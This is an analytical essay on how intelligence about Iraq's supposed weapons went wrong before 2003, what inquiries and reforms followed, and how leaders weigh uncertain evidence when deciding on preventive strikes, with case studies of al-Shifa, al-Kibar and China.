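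Energy Department scientists accepted that the tubes could work in centrifuges but thought Iraq had probably bought them for something else. Tests at the Oak Ridge laboratory indicated that centrifuges made with the tubes would enrich uranium inefficiently. A prototype centrifuge that Iraq had built before 1991 with German help had four or five times their capacity. With the new tubes, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges to make enough material for one bomb a year. It was ordering enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, far more than any country seeking a bomb had ever run.

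The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, agreed with Energy about the tubes. In its dissent, printed in the National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), INR also noted that Iraq had made unusually little effort to keep the purchases secret. It found no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme.

Energy nevertheless joined the majority on that larger question. It relied on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, its efforts to keep its nuclear scientists together, and reports that it was seeking uranium in Africa. The CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) would not have reached the same conclusion without the tubes, which Energy rejected as evidence. The phrase "most agencies" concealed this difference. An Energy analyst later told the WMD Commission that his department "didn't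 want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting".

The Survey Group found that the tubes were for rockets. It had been unclear why Iraq demanded such precise manufacturing for a simple weapon. Iraq's rockets were inaccurate, and the head of military industry made unreasonable demands and wanted quick results. Engineers feared blame and had no time to find the cause, so they tightened the specifications, hoping to make the rockets more accurate. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that the information available before the war had already pointed to rockets.

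### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The claim that Iraq made biological agents in laboratories on trucks came almost entirely from one Iraqi asylum seeker, a chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. German intelligence questioned him and refused to let the Americans do so. It passed summaries to the human intelligence branch of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports of his claims between January 2000 and September 2001. The branch saw its job as passing on information and did nothing to check whether he was reliable.

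The reports changed the official judgement. Earlier estimates had said that Iraq could have biological weapons, but the 2002 estimate said that it had them. The estimate cited three other sources, each of whom had supplied only one report. One of them, brought forward by an Iraqi exile group, was a known fabricator. The DIA had issued a warning about him in May 2002 but did not recall his report, and analysts were using the report again by July. Another source recanted in October 2003.

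By early 2001 Curveball's handlers had described him as "out of control". In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it was inclined to believe much of what he said. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that his trucks supposedly took, but analysts speculated that it was a temporary structure meant to deceive the satellites. The estimate called him "credible", apparently in the sense that the laboratories he described were technically feasible. Most readers would have taken it to mean that he was reliable.

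In autumn 2002 a CIA division chief asked a representative of the German service for access to Curveball. By the chief's account, the representative replied that Curveball had had a breakdown and might be a fabricator, but that his service would deny this if asked. At a meeting on 19 December, one of the chief's subordinates argued that the CIA should not rely on Curveball. A weapons analyst defended him, saying his reports were detailed and technically accurate, and her view prevailed. On 27 January 2003 the CIA station in Germany cautioned headquarters against using unverifiable information on so important a subject.

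The division chief said he warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, and later its director, George Tenet, on the night before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the UN. Both men denied it. The WMD Commission was confident that the doubts had reached McLaughlin in some form, but it found no evidence that anyone told Powell.

Investigators discredited Curveball's account once they could question people in Iraq. He had lost his government job in 1995, the year he said the programme began, and he claimed to have seen an accident kill 12 workers in 1998, when he was abroad. Two trailers that American officials first took for the laboratories he had described had almost certainly been built to produce hydrogen. The CIA interviewed him in March 2004 and withdrew his reporting in May. It believed he had lied to win asylum, but in 2011 he told *The Guardian* that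 he had lied to bring down Saddam Hussein.

### Uranium from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign service gave the CIA three reports that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium ore concentrate. The CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to ask about it. A former prime minister of Niger told Wilson he knew of no such contract. But he recalled an Iraqi delegation in 1999 that wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium.

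The estimate mentioned reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa but left them out of its key judgements, and the State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) called the claims "highly dubious". Iraq already had about 500 tons of uranium concentrate and low-enriched uranium at Tuwaitha, under annual IAEA inspection. The CIA had the claim removed from President Bush's speech of 7 October 2002, but he made it in his State of the Union address in January 2003, attributing it to the British government.

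By then American officials had held the documents behind the claim for over three months. An Italian journalist had given them to the US embassy in Rome on 9 October. INR soon doubted them, but the CIA did not examine them. The IAEA recognised them as forgeries as soon as it received copies. They contained misspellings and wrong official titles, and one referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA withdrew its three reports in April 2003.

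The Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991, and it found a record of an Iraqi embassy turning down an offer of uranium. But the official British review under Lord Butler concluded in 2004 that Bush's sentence was "well-founded", because Britain had intelligence about the 1999 visit that did not depend on the forgeries. Britain has not published that intelligence, so outsiders cannot settle the disagreement.

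### Chemical stocks

The agencies estimated that Iraq had 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agent, much of it made in the previous year. The lower figure came from an earlier estimate based on gaps in Iraq's accounts. The upper figure reflected Iraq's stocks before 1991 and the number of weapons it had for delivering the agent.

The evidence of new production was mainly satellite imagery. From spring 2002, analysts saw a distinctive type of tanker truck at ammunition depots. Iraq had used such trucks when it moved chemical weapons in the 1980s, so analysts inferred that the depots now held chemical weapons. They inferred from the number of trucks that Iraq had distributed the weapons to its forces, and from this that it must have resumed production. If each of these three inferences had an 80% chance of being right, given the one before, the chance that all three were right would be only about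 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Analysts did not carry the uncertainty from one inference to the next. The trucks could equally have been carrying water or standing by in case of fire.

The apparent increase in activity may also have been an illusion. In March 2002 the United States greatly expanded its satellite coverage of suspect sites, and some depots had no earlier series of pictures for comparison. Not all the analysts knew about the expansion, and those who didn't may have mistaken an increase in photographs for an increase in truck traffic.

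The human sources were weak as well. One described a castor-oil factory that could make the nerve agent sarin. Castor beans yield ricin, a different poison, so analysts assumed the factory could make both. They also believed Curveball's claim that Iraq had a hidden fleet of biological laboratories, which made hidden chemical weapons seem more likely. His fabrications thus supported two of the estimate's main judgements. No agency dissented on the chemical stocks. The Survey Group inspected the two sites where the signs had seemed strongest and found no chemical weapons at either.

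### Drones

Most agencies thought Iraq was developing small drones, probably to spread biological agents. Iraq had admitted that it once meant to convert a MiG-21 fighter for this purpose. Analysts believed it had replaced that project with another converted jet, and then with the small drones. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented. He thought the drones were so small that their main role was probably reconnaissance, although they could in principle carry biological agents.

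The suggestion that Iraq might attack the United States itself with drones rested on one purchase. An Iraqi buying agent had ordered autopilots and mapping software that covered only the 50 American states. The agent said he had ordered the maps by mistake. A CIA analyst at first thought he was lying, because the supplier's website did not show the software beside the autopilots, but then found that an earlier version of the page had. Several colleagues wanted to soften the wording of the estimate. Their concerns reached Tenet after the board that approves estimates had met, and he did not change the text. Bush used the claim on 7 October. By early March 2003 the CIA was telling policymakers that the purchase might have been inadvertent. The Survey Group found that the drones were for reconnaissance and electronic warfare.

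### What the public and the Security Council heard

Three days after the classified estimate, the CIA published *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), which the White House had requested in May. The two texts had developed separately, and when officials tried to reconcile them, they dropped phrases that marked a statement as a judgement. The classified text begins "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs", while the same sentence in the published paper begins "Iraq has continued". Readers could compare the two after the White House released excerpts of the classified version in July 2003. *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document as released*, an appendix to an Australian parliamentary report, underlines the words that the public had not seen.

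Powell spoke to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. He had spent days at CIA headquarters removing claims he thought were weak, including the one about uranium from Africa. He told the Council that "every statement I make today is backed up by sources, solid sources".

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper, October 2002 | Powell, 5 February 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes | Most agencies think they are for centrifuges; Energy and State dissent, with reasons | Most specialists think they are for centrifuges; "some" disagree | Most American experts think they are for centrifuges; "other experts" and Iraq say rockets |
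| Mobile laboratories | Iraq has them; the text cites several sources | Iraq has them | An eyewitness (Curveball) and three other sources, one of them the known fabricator |
| Chemical stocks | "Little specific information"; probably 100 to 500 tonnes | Probably a few hundred tonnes; the admission is gone | 100 to 500 tons, as a "conservative estimate" |
| Drones | Probably for biological agents; the Air Force disagrees | "Most analysts" think they are for biological agents | Iraq could use them against its neighbours or, if it transported them, the United States |

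The classified text also had faults. The agencies admitted in it that they knew even less about Iraq's nuclear programme than before the 1991 war, but only on page 13, after twice stating that the programme had restarted. Few outsiders could have read this admission, because in June 2004 the CIA was still withholding nearly all of the estimate. Only 14 of the 93 pages it gave the National Security Archive (2004), a research group in Washington, had any text on them.

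### What the inspectors reported

UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 after four years away. UNMOVIC, a UN commission under Hans Blix, covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles, while the IAEA, under Mohamed ElBaradei, covered nuclear work. UNMOVIC made 731 inspections at 411 sites before it withdrew on 18 March 2003. The IAEA had made 218 inspections at 141 sites by 7 March.

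Each side could use parts of the inspectors' first major report, on 27 January. ElBaradei had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme and asked for a few more months. Blix said that Iraq was giving access to sites but did not appear to have genuinely accepted disarmament. He cited an Iraqi air force document implying that 6,500 chemical bombs were unaccounted for, but said he was not asserting that they still existed.

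On 14 February Blix reported that inspectors had found no banned weapons apart from a small number of empty chemical munitions. He also said that the movement of munitions in Powell's satellite pictures could have been routine. By 7 March Iraq had begun destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and inspectors who had looked for mobile biological laboratories had found none. Blix thought the remaining disarmament tasks would take months. ElBaradei told the Council that the documents on Niger were not authentic and that he had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. After three months of inspections he had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear programme.

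These findings directly addressed the main American claims, yet the invasion began less than two weeks later, partly because many analysts and officials did not treat a failure to find weapons as evidence that there were none. In a memorandum for a senior policymaker, the CIA had written that "years of fruitless searches" for the mobile laboratories by earlier inspectors "indicate they are well hidden". The CIA had also dismissed the rocket explanation for the tubes as a cover story. On 16 March Vice-President Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong and recalled that the IAEA had missed Iraq's programme before 1991.

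Washington and London also demanded that Iraq account for all its past weapons, which inspectors could not do on its behalf, so the missing bombs counted against Iraq whether or not they existed. Meanwhile, a large invasion force was waiting in the Gulf, and commanders did not want to fight in the summer heat. The Butler review found it surprising that neither British policymakers nor British intelligence had reassessed their evidence as the inspections kept producing negative results.

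### Why Saddam Hussein left the question open

Iraq secretly destroyed most of its hidden weapons in 1991, after inspections proved more intrusive than it had expected, and could not later prove what it had done. Very few people knew of the decision. Even some senior Iraqi officers believed in 2003 that a plan to use chemical weapons existed, though they knew nothing about it.

The Survey Group's final report, which Charles Duelfer oversaw in 2004, attributes the ambiguity to two conflicting aims. Saddam wanted the UN to lift its sanctions, which required him to disarm. He also wanted Iran to think he might still have chemical weapons, which he believed had saved him in the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s. According to Duelfer, Saddam hoped to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended. Saddam gave an FBI interrogator a similar account of his concern about Iran, saying he feared it more than the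 consequences of keeping inspectors out.

This account relies heavily on interviews with prisoners, and the Survey Group found no written plan for reviving the programmes. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used captured Iraqi records, puts less weight on deliberate bluff in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020). She argues that Iraqi leaders feared punishment if they admitted past deceptions and that they struggled to make their own officials cooperate with inspectors. The two explanations are compatible, and both help explain why Iraq acted as if it had something to hide.

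### Analytic error or political pressure

The first inquiries mainly blamed the analysts. The Senate Intelligence Committee's report of July 2004 found that most of the estimate's main conclusions were overstated or unsupported, as PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004) reported. The committee blamed "group think" and found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgements. The WMD Commission agreed after questioning the analysts, who all denied changing a judgement under pressure. In Britain, Butler found no deliberate distortion, but he criticised the government's public dossier of September 2002 for leaving out warnings about how thin the intelligence was.

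None of this settled how leaders had used the intelligence. Levi pointed out in *Technical Difficulties* (2004) that the Senate committee had left the Bush administration's alleged exaggerations for a later report. The WMD Commission had no authority to examine the subject. Senator Ron Wyden, a committee member, voted for the 2004 report but attached a statement about policy failures as well as intelligence failures (Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden Releases Additional Views on Senate Intelligence Report*, 2004).

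The committee did not publish its later report until June 2008, and most of its Republican members opposed it. The committee found that the agencies' estimates had generally supported what officials said about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but that officials had not conveyed the agencies' disagreements. Statements that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners, or that Saddam was ready to give terrorists such weapons, went beyond the intelligence or contradicted it.

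Sir John Chilcot's British inquiry, which reported in 2016, had access to the records of the prime minister, Tony Blair, and published a July 2002 note in which Blair told Bush, "I will be with you, whatever". Chilcot concluded that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options, and that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. He found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the text of the dossier, but thought ministers should have challenged the intelligence.

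The timing is strong evidence of analytic error. Analysts raised their assessment of Iraq's biological weapons in 2000, under President Clinton, because of Curveball's reports, and the CIA formed its view of the tubes before the attacks of September 2001. Foreign intelligence services that did not answer to Bush also believed that Iraq had weapons, although some relied on the same shared reports. Three agencies or departments recorded dissents in the estimate. The CIA also backed away from the claim that Iraqi drones could threaten the American homeland in the months before the war, when doing so was least welcome.

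Those who emphasise pressure on analysts can cite the climate at the time. The intelligence officer responsible for the Middle East described a general conviction that war was coming, though he added that the evidence would have led analysts to the same conclusions anyway. Analysts at the CIA's weapons centre said their managers rewarded the consensus view, and two who pressed for corrections after the invasion said they had been told to leave. On the eve of Powell's speech, a CIA official answered a colleague's doubts about Curveball by writing that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say". According to a British record of a July 2002 meeting, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service reported back from Washington that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy".

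Most of the crucial misreadings began before the push for war, so analytic error better explains how the agencies came to believe that Iraq had the weapons. The push for war better explains why so few people tried to correct those misreadings, and why the public versions of the intelligence lost their caveats. The inquiries found that no one ordered analysts to change a judgement, but this does not rule out pressure, since analysts who expect a dissent to be unwelcome may never write one. Difficulty publishing dissent was not limited to work on Iraq, however. In a survey of April 2004, 17% of staff at the weapons centre said that some managers made it hard to publish opposing views, compared with 23% across the CIA's analytical directorate.

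### The reforms and what they have achieved

The first changes dealt with sources. The DIA began attaching warnings to reports from known fabricators, and in September 2004 the CIA introduced fuller descriptions of its sources so that analysts could better judge their reliability. Each agency that supplied reports for a national estimate now had to review their sources before the estimate went out. Britain created a professional head of intelligence analysis and strengthened the checks on its own agents' reports.

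In December 2004 Congress created a Director of National Intelligence and required the agencies to arrange for alternative analysis, in which a separate group tests the main conclusion or argues for a different one. Since 2007 a directive has required all American intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, consider other explanations, and state how uncertain they are and why. From that year published estimates also included definitions of their terms for probability and confidence.

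These rules would have exposed several of the faults in the 2002 analysis, including the dependence on Curveball and the chain of inferences about trucks. They might not have changed the conclusions, because CIA analysts had known about many of Curveball's problems before the estimate and still believed him.

Few studies have tested the new methods. In 2018 David Mandel and colleagues published an experiment with 50 intelligence analysts, half of whom had trained in a standard technique for comparing rival hypotheses. The trained group was better at recognising which information was useful, but its probability judgements were slightly less accurate than the other group's. Accuracy improved substantially when the researchers averaged the judgements of several analysts and adjusted them mathematically to make the probabilities consistent.

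## How leaders decide to strike on uncertain evidence

Better analysis gives a leader a more accurate probability that a weapons programme exists, but the leader still has to decide whether that probability is high enough to justify an attack. That depends on what a strike would achieve if the programme is real, what harm it would do if there is none, and whether there is time to find out more. Leaders with the same evidence have therefore reached opposite decisions, as Israeli and American leaders did over Syria in 2007.

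### A threshold for striking

Let p be the probability that the programme exists, B the attacker's net benefit from striking a real one, and K its net loss from striking where there is none. If not striking is valued at zero, the expected value of a strike is pB − (1 − p)K, which is positive only if p exceeds K/(K + B). If striking a real programme would gain the attacker 60 units and striking an innocent factory would lose it 20, the threshold is 20/(20 + 60), or 25%. At exactly that probability, three out of four strikes would hit a country with no programme.

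The benefit, B, shrinks if the bombs miss part of the programme or the target rebuilds it within a few years. If B halves to 30, the threshold rises to 20/(20 + 30), or 40%, so leaders need stronger evidence to justify a less effective strike.

Retaliation raises the threshold further, because it can follow whether or not the programme is real. If R is the expected harm from escalation in either case, the threshold becomes (K + R)/(K + B). With the original values and an R of 20, the threshold is 50%. If R reaches 60, the strike is not worthwhile even when leaders are certain the programme is real.

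### Waiting for inspections

A leader can often wait for inspectors to report before deciding whether to strike. Suppose inspectors would report a weapons programme in 80% of cases where one exists and 10% of cases where none does. But waiting gives the target time to move equipment underground, which lowers the value of striking a real programme from 60 to 50.

| Starting probability | Value of striking at once | Value of inspecting first |
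|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 8.5 |
| 40% | 12 | 14.8 |
| 60% | 28 | 23.2 |
| 90% | 52 | 43 |

At a starting probability of 40%, striking at once is worth 0.4 × 60 − 0.6 × 20, or 12. If the leader waits and strikes only after a positive report, the chance of hitting a real programme is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%, and the chance of hitting an innocent target is 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%. Waiting is therefore worth 0.32 × 50 − 0.06 × 20, or 14.8. Striking at once would be better if delay cut the value of a later strike below about 41.

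With these figures, inspections are worth the delay when the starting probability is between about 5% and 47%. At 90%, they are useless because the leader would strike whatever the inspectors reported. Even if they found nothing, the probability would fall only to 67%, still well above the threshold. Officials who were almost certain about Iraq in 2003 were in much the same position. Their mistake was to be so certain, which made more inspections look like mere delay.

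Waiting is also worth more when confidence in the estimate is low, because new information is then more likely to change it.

Every number in these calculations is open to dispute. Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, observes that the most important judgements about uncertainty in international politics also tend to be the most subjective. The single probability p combines several claims: that a building is a reactor, that the reactor is for making bombs, and that the bombs would threaten the attacker. The values are also subjective, because a leader may count foreign civilian deaths in full, in part or not at all, and the target's government would set K far higher than the attacker does.

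A larger problem is that the model assumes leaders weigh the evidence before they decide. A leader who has already chosen war can make the calculation support it by picking out the reports that raise p or by claiming a benefit that nobody can check.

### The one percent doctrine

The best-known argument for a very low threshold takes its name from *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), a book by the journalist Ron Suskind. By his account, Vice-President Dick Cheney heard a briefing in November 2001 about Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met the al-Qaeda leader Osama bin Laden. Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

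The threshold K/(K + B) falls to 1% when B is 99 times K. A nuclear explosion in a city could easily be 99 times as bad as some mistaken responses. In this case the United States pressed Pakistan, which detained and questioned the scientists, and a mistake would have done little harm. A mistaken invasion does far more harm, so the same 1% chance would justify one only if the harm it averted were proportionally greater. Treating a 1% chance as a certainty skips this comparison, because setting p to 100% removes the harm of a mistaken response from the calculation.

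In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares the doctrine with strong versions of the precautionary principle in environmental policy. He objects to both because precautions carry risks of their own, and a war fought to prevent one disaster may cause another. The doctrine also works badly when suspicions are common. A government that attacked on 100 separate suspicions, each with a 1% chance of being right, would on average hit 99 innocent targets.

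Suskind says the doctrine guided much of American policy after 2001, including the invasion of Iraq. But Iraq is weak evidence for this, because officials said they were sure that Iraq had banned weapons, and leaders who believe that do not need a special rule for remote possibilities.

### Why a future bomb can cause a war now

James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* is about why states sometimes fight when both sides should prefer a settlement that reflects the likely result of the war and spares them the losses. One of Fearon's explanations is that a state gaining power cannot credibly promise not to use it later.

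Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. The stronger state has an 80% chance of winning a war today, and each side would suffer losses worth 10 from fighting, so the stronger state expects 70 from war (0.8 × 100 − 10). Once its rival has a bomb, the stronger state's chance of winning falls to 40%. The rival would then expect 50 from war (0.6 × 100 − 10), so it would concede at most 50. The rival can promise today to concede 75, which both sides would prefer to fighting, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is armed. Leaving aside anything it might gain in the meantime, the stronger state does better by attacking now, because the expected shift in power, 40 points, is larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, 20.

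Governments have to guess how much a bomb would shift the balance of power. The model in *Peaceful Uncertainty* suggests that when states must estimate such shifts from past and present capabilities, their inability to trust each other's promises still causes wars, but fewer than older models predict.

Uncertainty about whether a rival is arming can make war more likely. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, treat arming as a state's choice. If other states could see that choice, the threat of attack would deter it and peace would hold. But a state that can arm in secret may hope to finish a weapon before its enemies find out. Its enemies know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

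The threshold model can show how often such attacks would be mistaken. Suppose the attacker learns nothing useful before it decides, and the target knows the attacker's threshold. The attacker would always strike a target that was very likely to be arming, which would make arming pointless. But it would never strike a target that never armed, so such a target could safely start. In the only stable outcome, the target arms with a probability equal to the threshold, which leaves the attacker undecided. At a threshold of 25%, three-quarters of attacks therefore hit a target that is not arming. If better bombs raise B from 60 to 180, the threshold drops to 10%. The target then arms less often, but nine-tenths of attacks are mistakes. Debs and Monteiro similarly find, in a fuller model, that more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that have not armed.

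Debs and Monteiro use their theory to explain the Iraq War. The political scientist David Lake had argued in 2010 that rational bargaining explains only part of that war. He emphasised biased decision-making and both governments' failure to revise their beliefs about each other.

A state may also delay an attack until a rival's bomb seems imminent. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state that does this when it has no deal with the rival and only imperfect intelligence about the rival's programme. Chance affects both when the programme advances and when the watching state finds out, so the rival sometimes gets the bomb before anyone reacts, and the watching state sometimes goes to war by mistake. Better intelligence does not necessarily solve this problem. Chicago Policy Review's summary of the model, *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting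 Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, warns that a policy meant to discourage one state from seeking the bomb may encourage another.

Bas and Coe conclude that deals to stop a weapons programme are most likely when it is rudimentary or seems close to success. A late deal has to offer the state more, even though it comes with a threat of immediate attack. A state that expects a late offer therefore has a reason to refuse an early one and keep building.

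These models mostly leave out differences between leaders. Rachel Whitlark argues in *All Options on the Table* (2021) that presidents and prime ministers take office with settled beliefs about how dangerous proliferation is and whether deterrence would restrain a new nuclear state. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2018) review of her earlier article, leaders who are confident of managing a nuclear-armed enemy may never discuss an attack. Such leaders have set B in the threshold low before they see any intelligence.

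### Al-Shifa, 1998

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. Thirteen days later the United States fired cruise missiles at training camps in Afghanistan and at the al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan.

The main evidence against the plant was a soil sample that a CIA agent had collected near its entrance in December 1997. A laboratory found that it contained EMPTA, an ingredient in one method of making the nerve agent VX. American officials said that EMPTA had no commercial use and that Iraq had used the same method. They connected the plant to bin Laden through money he had put into Sudan's military industries.

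Some officials thought this was too little evidence. On 11 August Mary McCarthy, an intelligence specialist on the National Security Council staff, advised that the government would need much better intelligence on the plant before it seriously considered any options. The national security adviser, Sandy Berger, asked what officials would say if they spared the plant and someone then released nerve gas in the New York subway. Cheney made a similar argument three years later with the one percent doctrine.

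The American account began to lose credibility once reporters visited the ruins. The plant had supplied a large share of Sudan's medicines, more than half by some estimates, though officials had described it as a guarded site that sold none. Officials also had not known that a businessman named Salah Idris had bought the plant about five months before the attack. The US Treasury froze his bank accounts, then released them in May 1999 after he sued.

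The chemical evidence also came into question. Officials at the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, said that EMPTA could have legitimate uses, and chemists warned that a laboratory might mistake a common insecticide for it. Idris's lawyers hired an American chemist, Thomas Tullius, who found no EMPTA in samples from the site. His result is not conclusive, because he worked for the owner's side and the samples were taken about two months after the strike. Senior Clinton administration officials kept defending the strike, but the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the government's handling of al-Qaeda, reported in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

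The strike made sense only if al-Shifa had some part in making VX and bin Laden could obtain it. If each claim independently had an even chance of being true, the chance that both were true was only 25%. Waiting would also have lost fairly little, since the plant could not move and a second soil sample would have tested the central claim about VX. But officials feared another attack soon and wanted to answer the embassy bombings with simultaneous strikes of their own.

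President Clinton considered the harm a mistaken strike could do. He dropped a second Sudanese target, a tannery linked to bin Laden, from the strike list because destroying it would endanger civilians and do little to hinder terrorism.

The missiles that hit al-Shifa killed one person, a night watchman. Werner Daum, Germany's ambassador to Sudan at the time, later guessed that several tens of thousands of people had died for lack of medicine, but nobody has counted those deaths. The 9/11 Commission thought the weak evidence on al-Shifa was probably one of the things that made leaders more reluctant to use force against bin Laden afterwards.

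### Al-Kibar, 2007

In spring 2007 Israel showed the United States photographs taken inside a large building at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria. They appeared to show a reactor like the one North Korea used to make plutonium at Yongbyon. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that the agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. The reactor had no obvious equipment for generating electricity, which suggested that it was meant to make plutonium. But the agencies had not found a plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel or any work on a bomb.

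Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked Bush to destroy the building. Bush wrote in his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), that he could not justify attacking a sovereign state unless his intelligence agencies would call the site a weapons programme. He proposed exposing the reactor and demanding that Syria dismantle it under inspection, with force in reserve. Cheney argued for an American strike, but with the failure to find weapons in Iraq still recent, none of Bush's other advisers supported him.

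Olmert had much the same evidence but more reason to act on it. Syria was a hostile neighbour, so Israel stood to gain more from destroying a real weapons programme. Delay was also riskier for Israel. According to the BESA Center, Israel wanted to strike before Syria loaded the fuel, because a later attack would have risked radioactive fallout. Diplomacy might have taken long enough for Syria to start the reactor. Israel bombed it on 6 September 2007 and did not publicly admit doing so until 2018. The silence made escalation less likely, because Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could hold back from retaliating without being openly humiliated.

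Syria denied that it had built a reactor, and it cleared the site and obstructed the IAEA's investigation (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). It was also unclear where Syria would have got fuel for a reactor, and Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said in June 2008 that he saw no sign that it had any.

The answer came after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Inspectors had already taken samples that year from three locations connected to al-Kibar, and these contained processed uranium (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria*, 2025). In July 2026 the new government told the IAEA about a hidden store. Inspectors had to tear down walls to reach it, according to their director, Rafael Grossi (ABC News, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026). They found about 73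 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods (Murphy, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, 2026). That is roughly one full load for a reactor of Yongbyon's size.

Excavations at al-Kibar also uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. Grossi said in September 2026 that the reactor had been "almost completed" and was of a type that produces weapons material very efficiently. News reports differ on how firmly the IAEA stated its finding. Murphy wrote that the agency had confirmed a reactor, while Reuters' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* kept the older wording, "very likely". The British government regards the matter as settled, but in *Syria*, its statement to the IAEA Board, Farrey (2026) asks where the uranium came from.

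The reactor's purpose is less certain. The IAEA's 2026 report links one of the related locations to "planned reprocessing activities", according to ABC News' *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad* (2026). Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel, a step for which American agencies had found no plant in 2007. Evidence that Syria planned it makes a weapons purpose more likely. But the IAEA found no working reprocessing plant, and no public evidence shows that Syria ever separated plutonium, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava's *Hetvenhárom tonna urán került elő Szíriában, lezárták az Aszad-korszak atomügyét*. Grossi said that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged". On 9 September 2026 the Board ended its 2011 finding of non-compliance without objection.

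The American agencies were therefore right about the reactor, and had reason to be less sure about a weapons programme. The discoveries do not show that Bush was wrong to refuse, because nobody tried the inspections he proposed. Such a decision can take many years to check. Outsiders learned where the fuel was nineteen years after the strike, and only because the government that had hidden it fell.

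### China, 1963–64 and 1969

American officials had no doubt that China was trying to build a bomb, but they disagreed about how much it mattered. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". Another official remembered him wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy China's few nuclear plants.

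His national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, later dismissed such discussions as mere talk, but declassified documents contradict him. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) shows that officials began contingency plans for air attacks and that Bundy himself sounded out Soviet diplomats about joint action. After Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev turned the Americans down, they discussed a commando raid with the Nationalist government on Taiwan.

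Kennedy's officials explored all this without a thorough study of what a Chinese bomb would change. Robert Johnson, a State Department official, produced one in late 1963. He expected the United States to keep such a large nuclear advantage that a Chinese bomb would neither seriously threaten American interests nor alter the balance of power in East Asia. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his forecast that the main military problems would still be border clashes and "revolutionary wars". According to the National Security Archive, a State Department study from October 1963 described a bomb as useful to China for deterring attacks on its own territory. Johnson also warned of serious political damage if the United States attacked without the Soviet Union. His analysis weakened the case for a strike, even though the programme's existence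 was still almost certain.

Lyndon Johnson, who succeeded Kennedy in November 1963, did not attack. In September 1964 his senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test than strike without provocation, although they might reconsider if war broke out for another reason. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October. The bomb used highly enriched uranium, but American analysts had expected plutonium. That error could have caused a raid to fail by directing it at the wrong plants.

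Whitlark attributes the change in policy to the two presidents' beliefs. Kennedy was pessimistic about proliferation, while Johnson was more confident that the United States could live with a nuclear China. But President Johnson also had a careful study by Robert Johnson to rely on, further evidence that Moscow would not help, and an election campaign to fight. Because their circumstances differed so much, comparing the two presidents cannot show how much belief mattered by itself. Bundy, who served both of them, was still attracted to using force after the study appeared.

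Five years later the Soviet Union was considering an attack on China. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought in March 1969 over Zhenbao, an island in the Ussuri river on their border. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. President Nixon had already told his advisers that a Chinese defeat would be against American interests. On 5 September Elliot Richardson, a senior State Department official, said publicly that a major escalation would deeply concern the United States.

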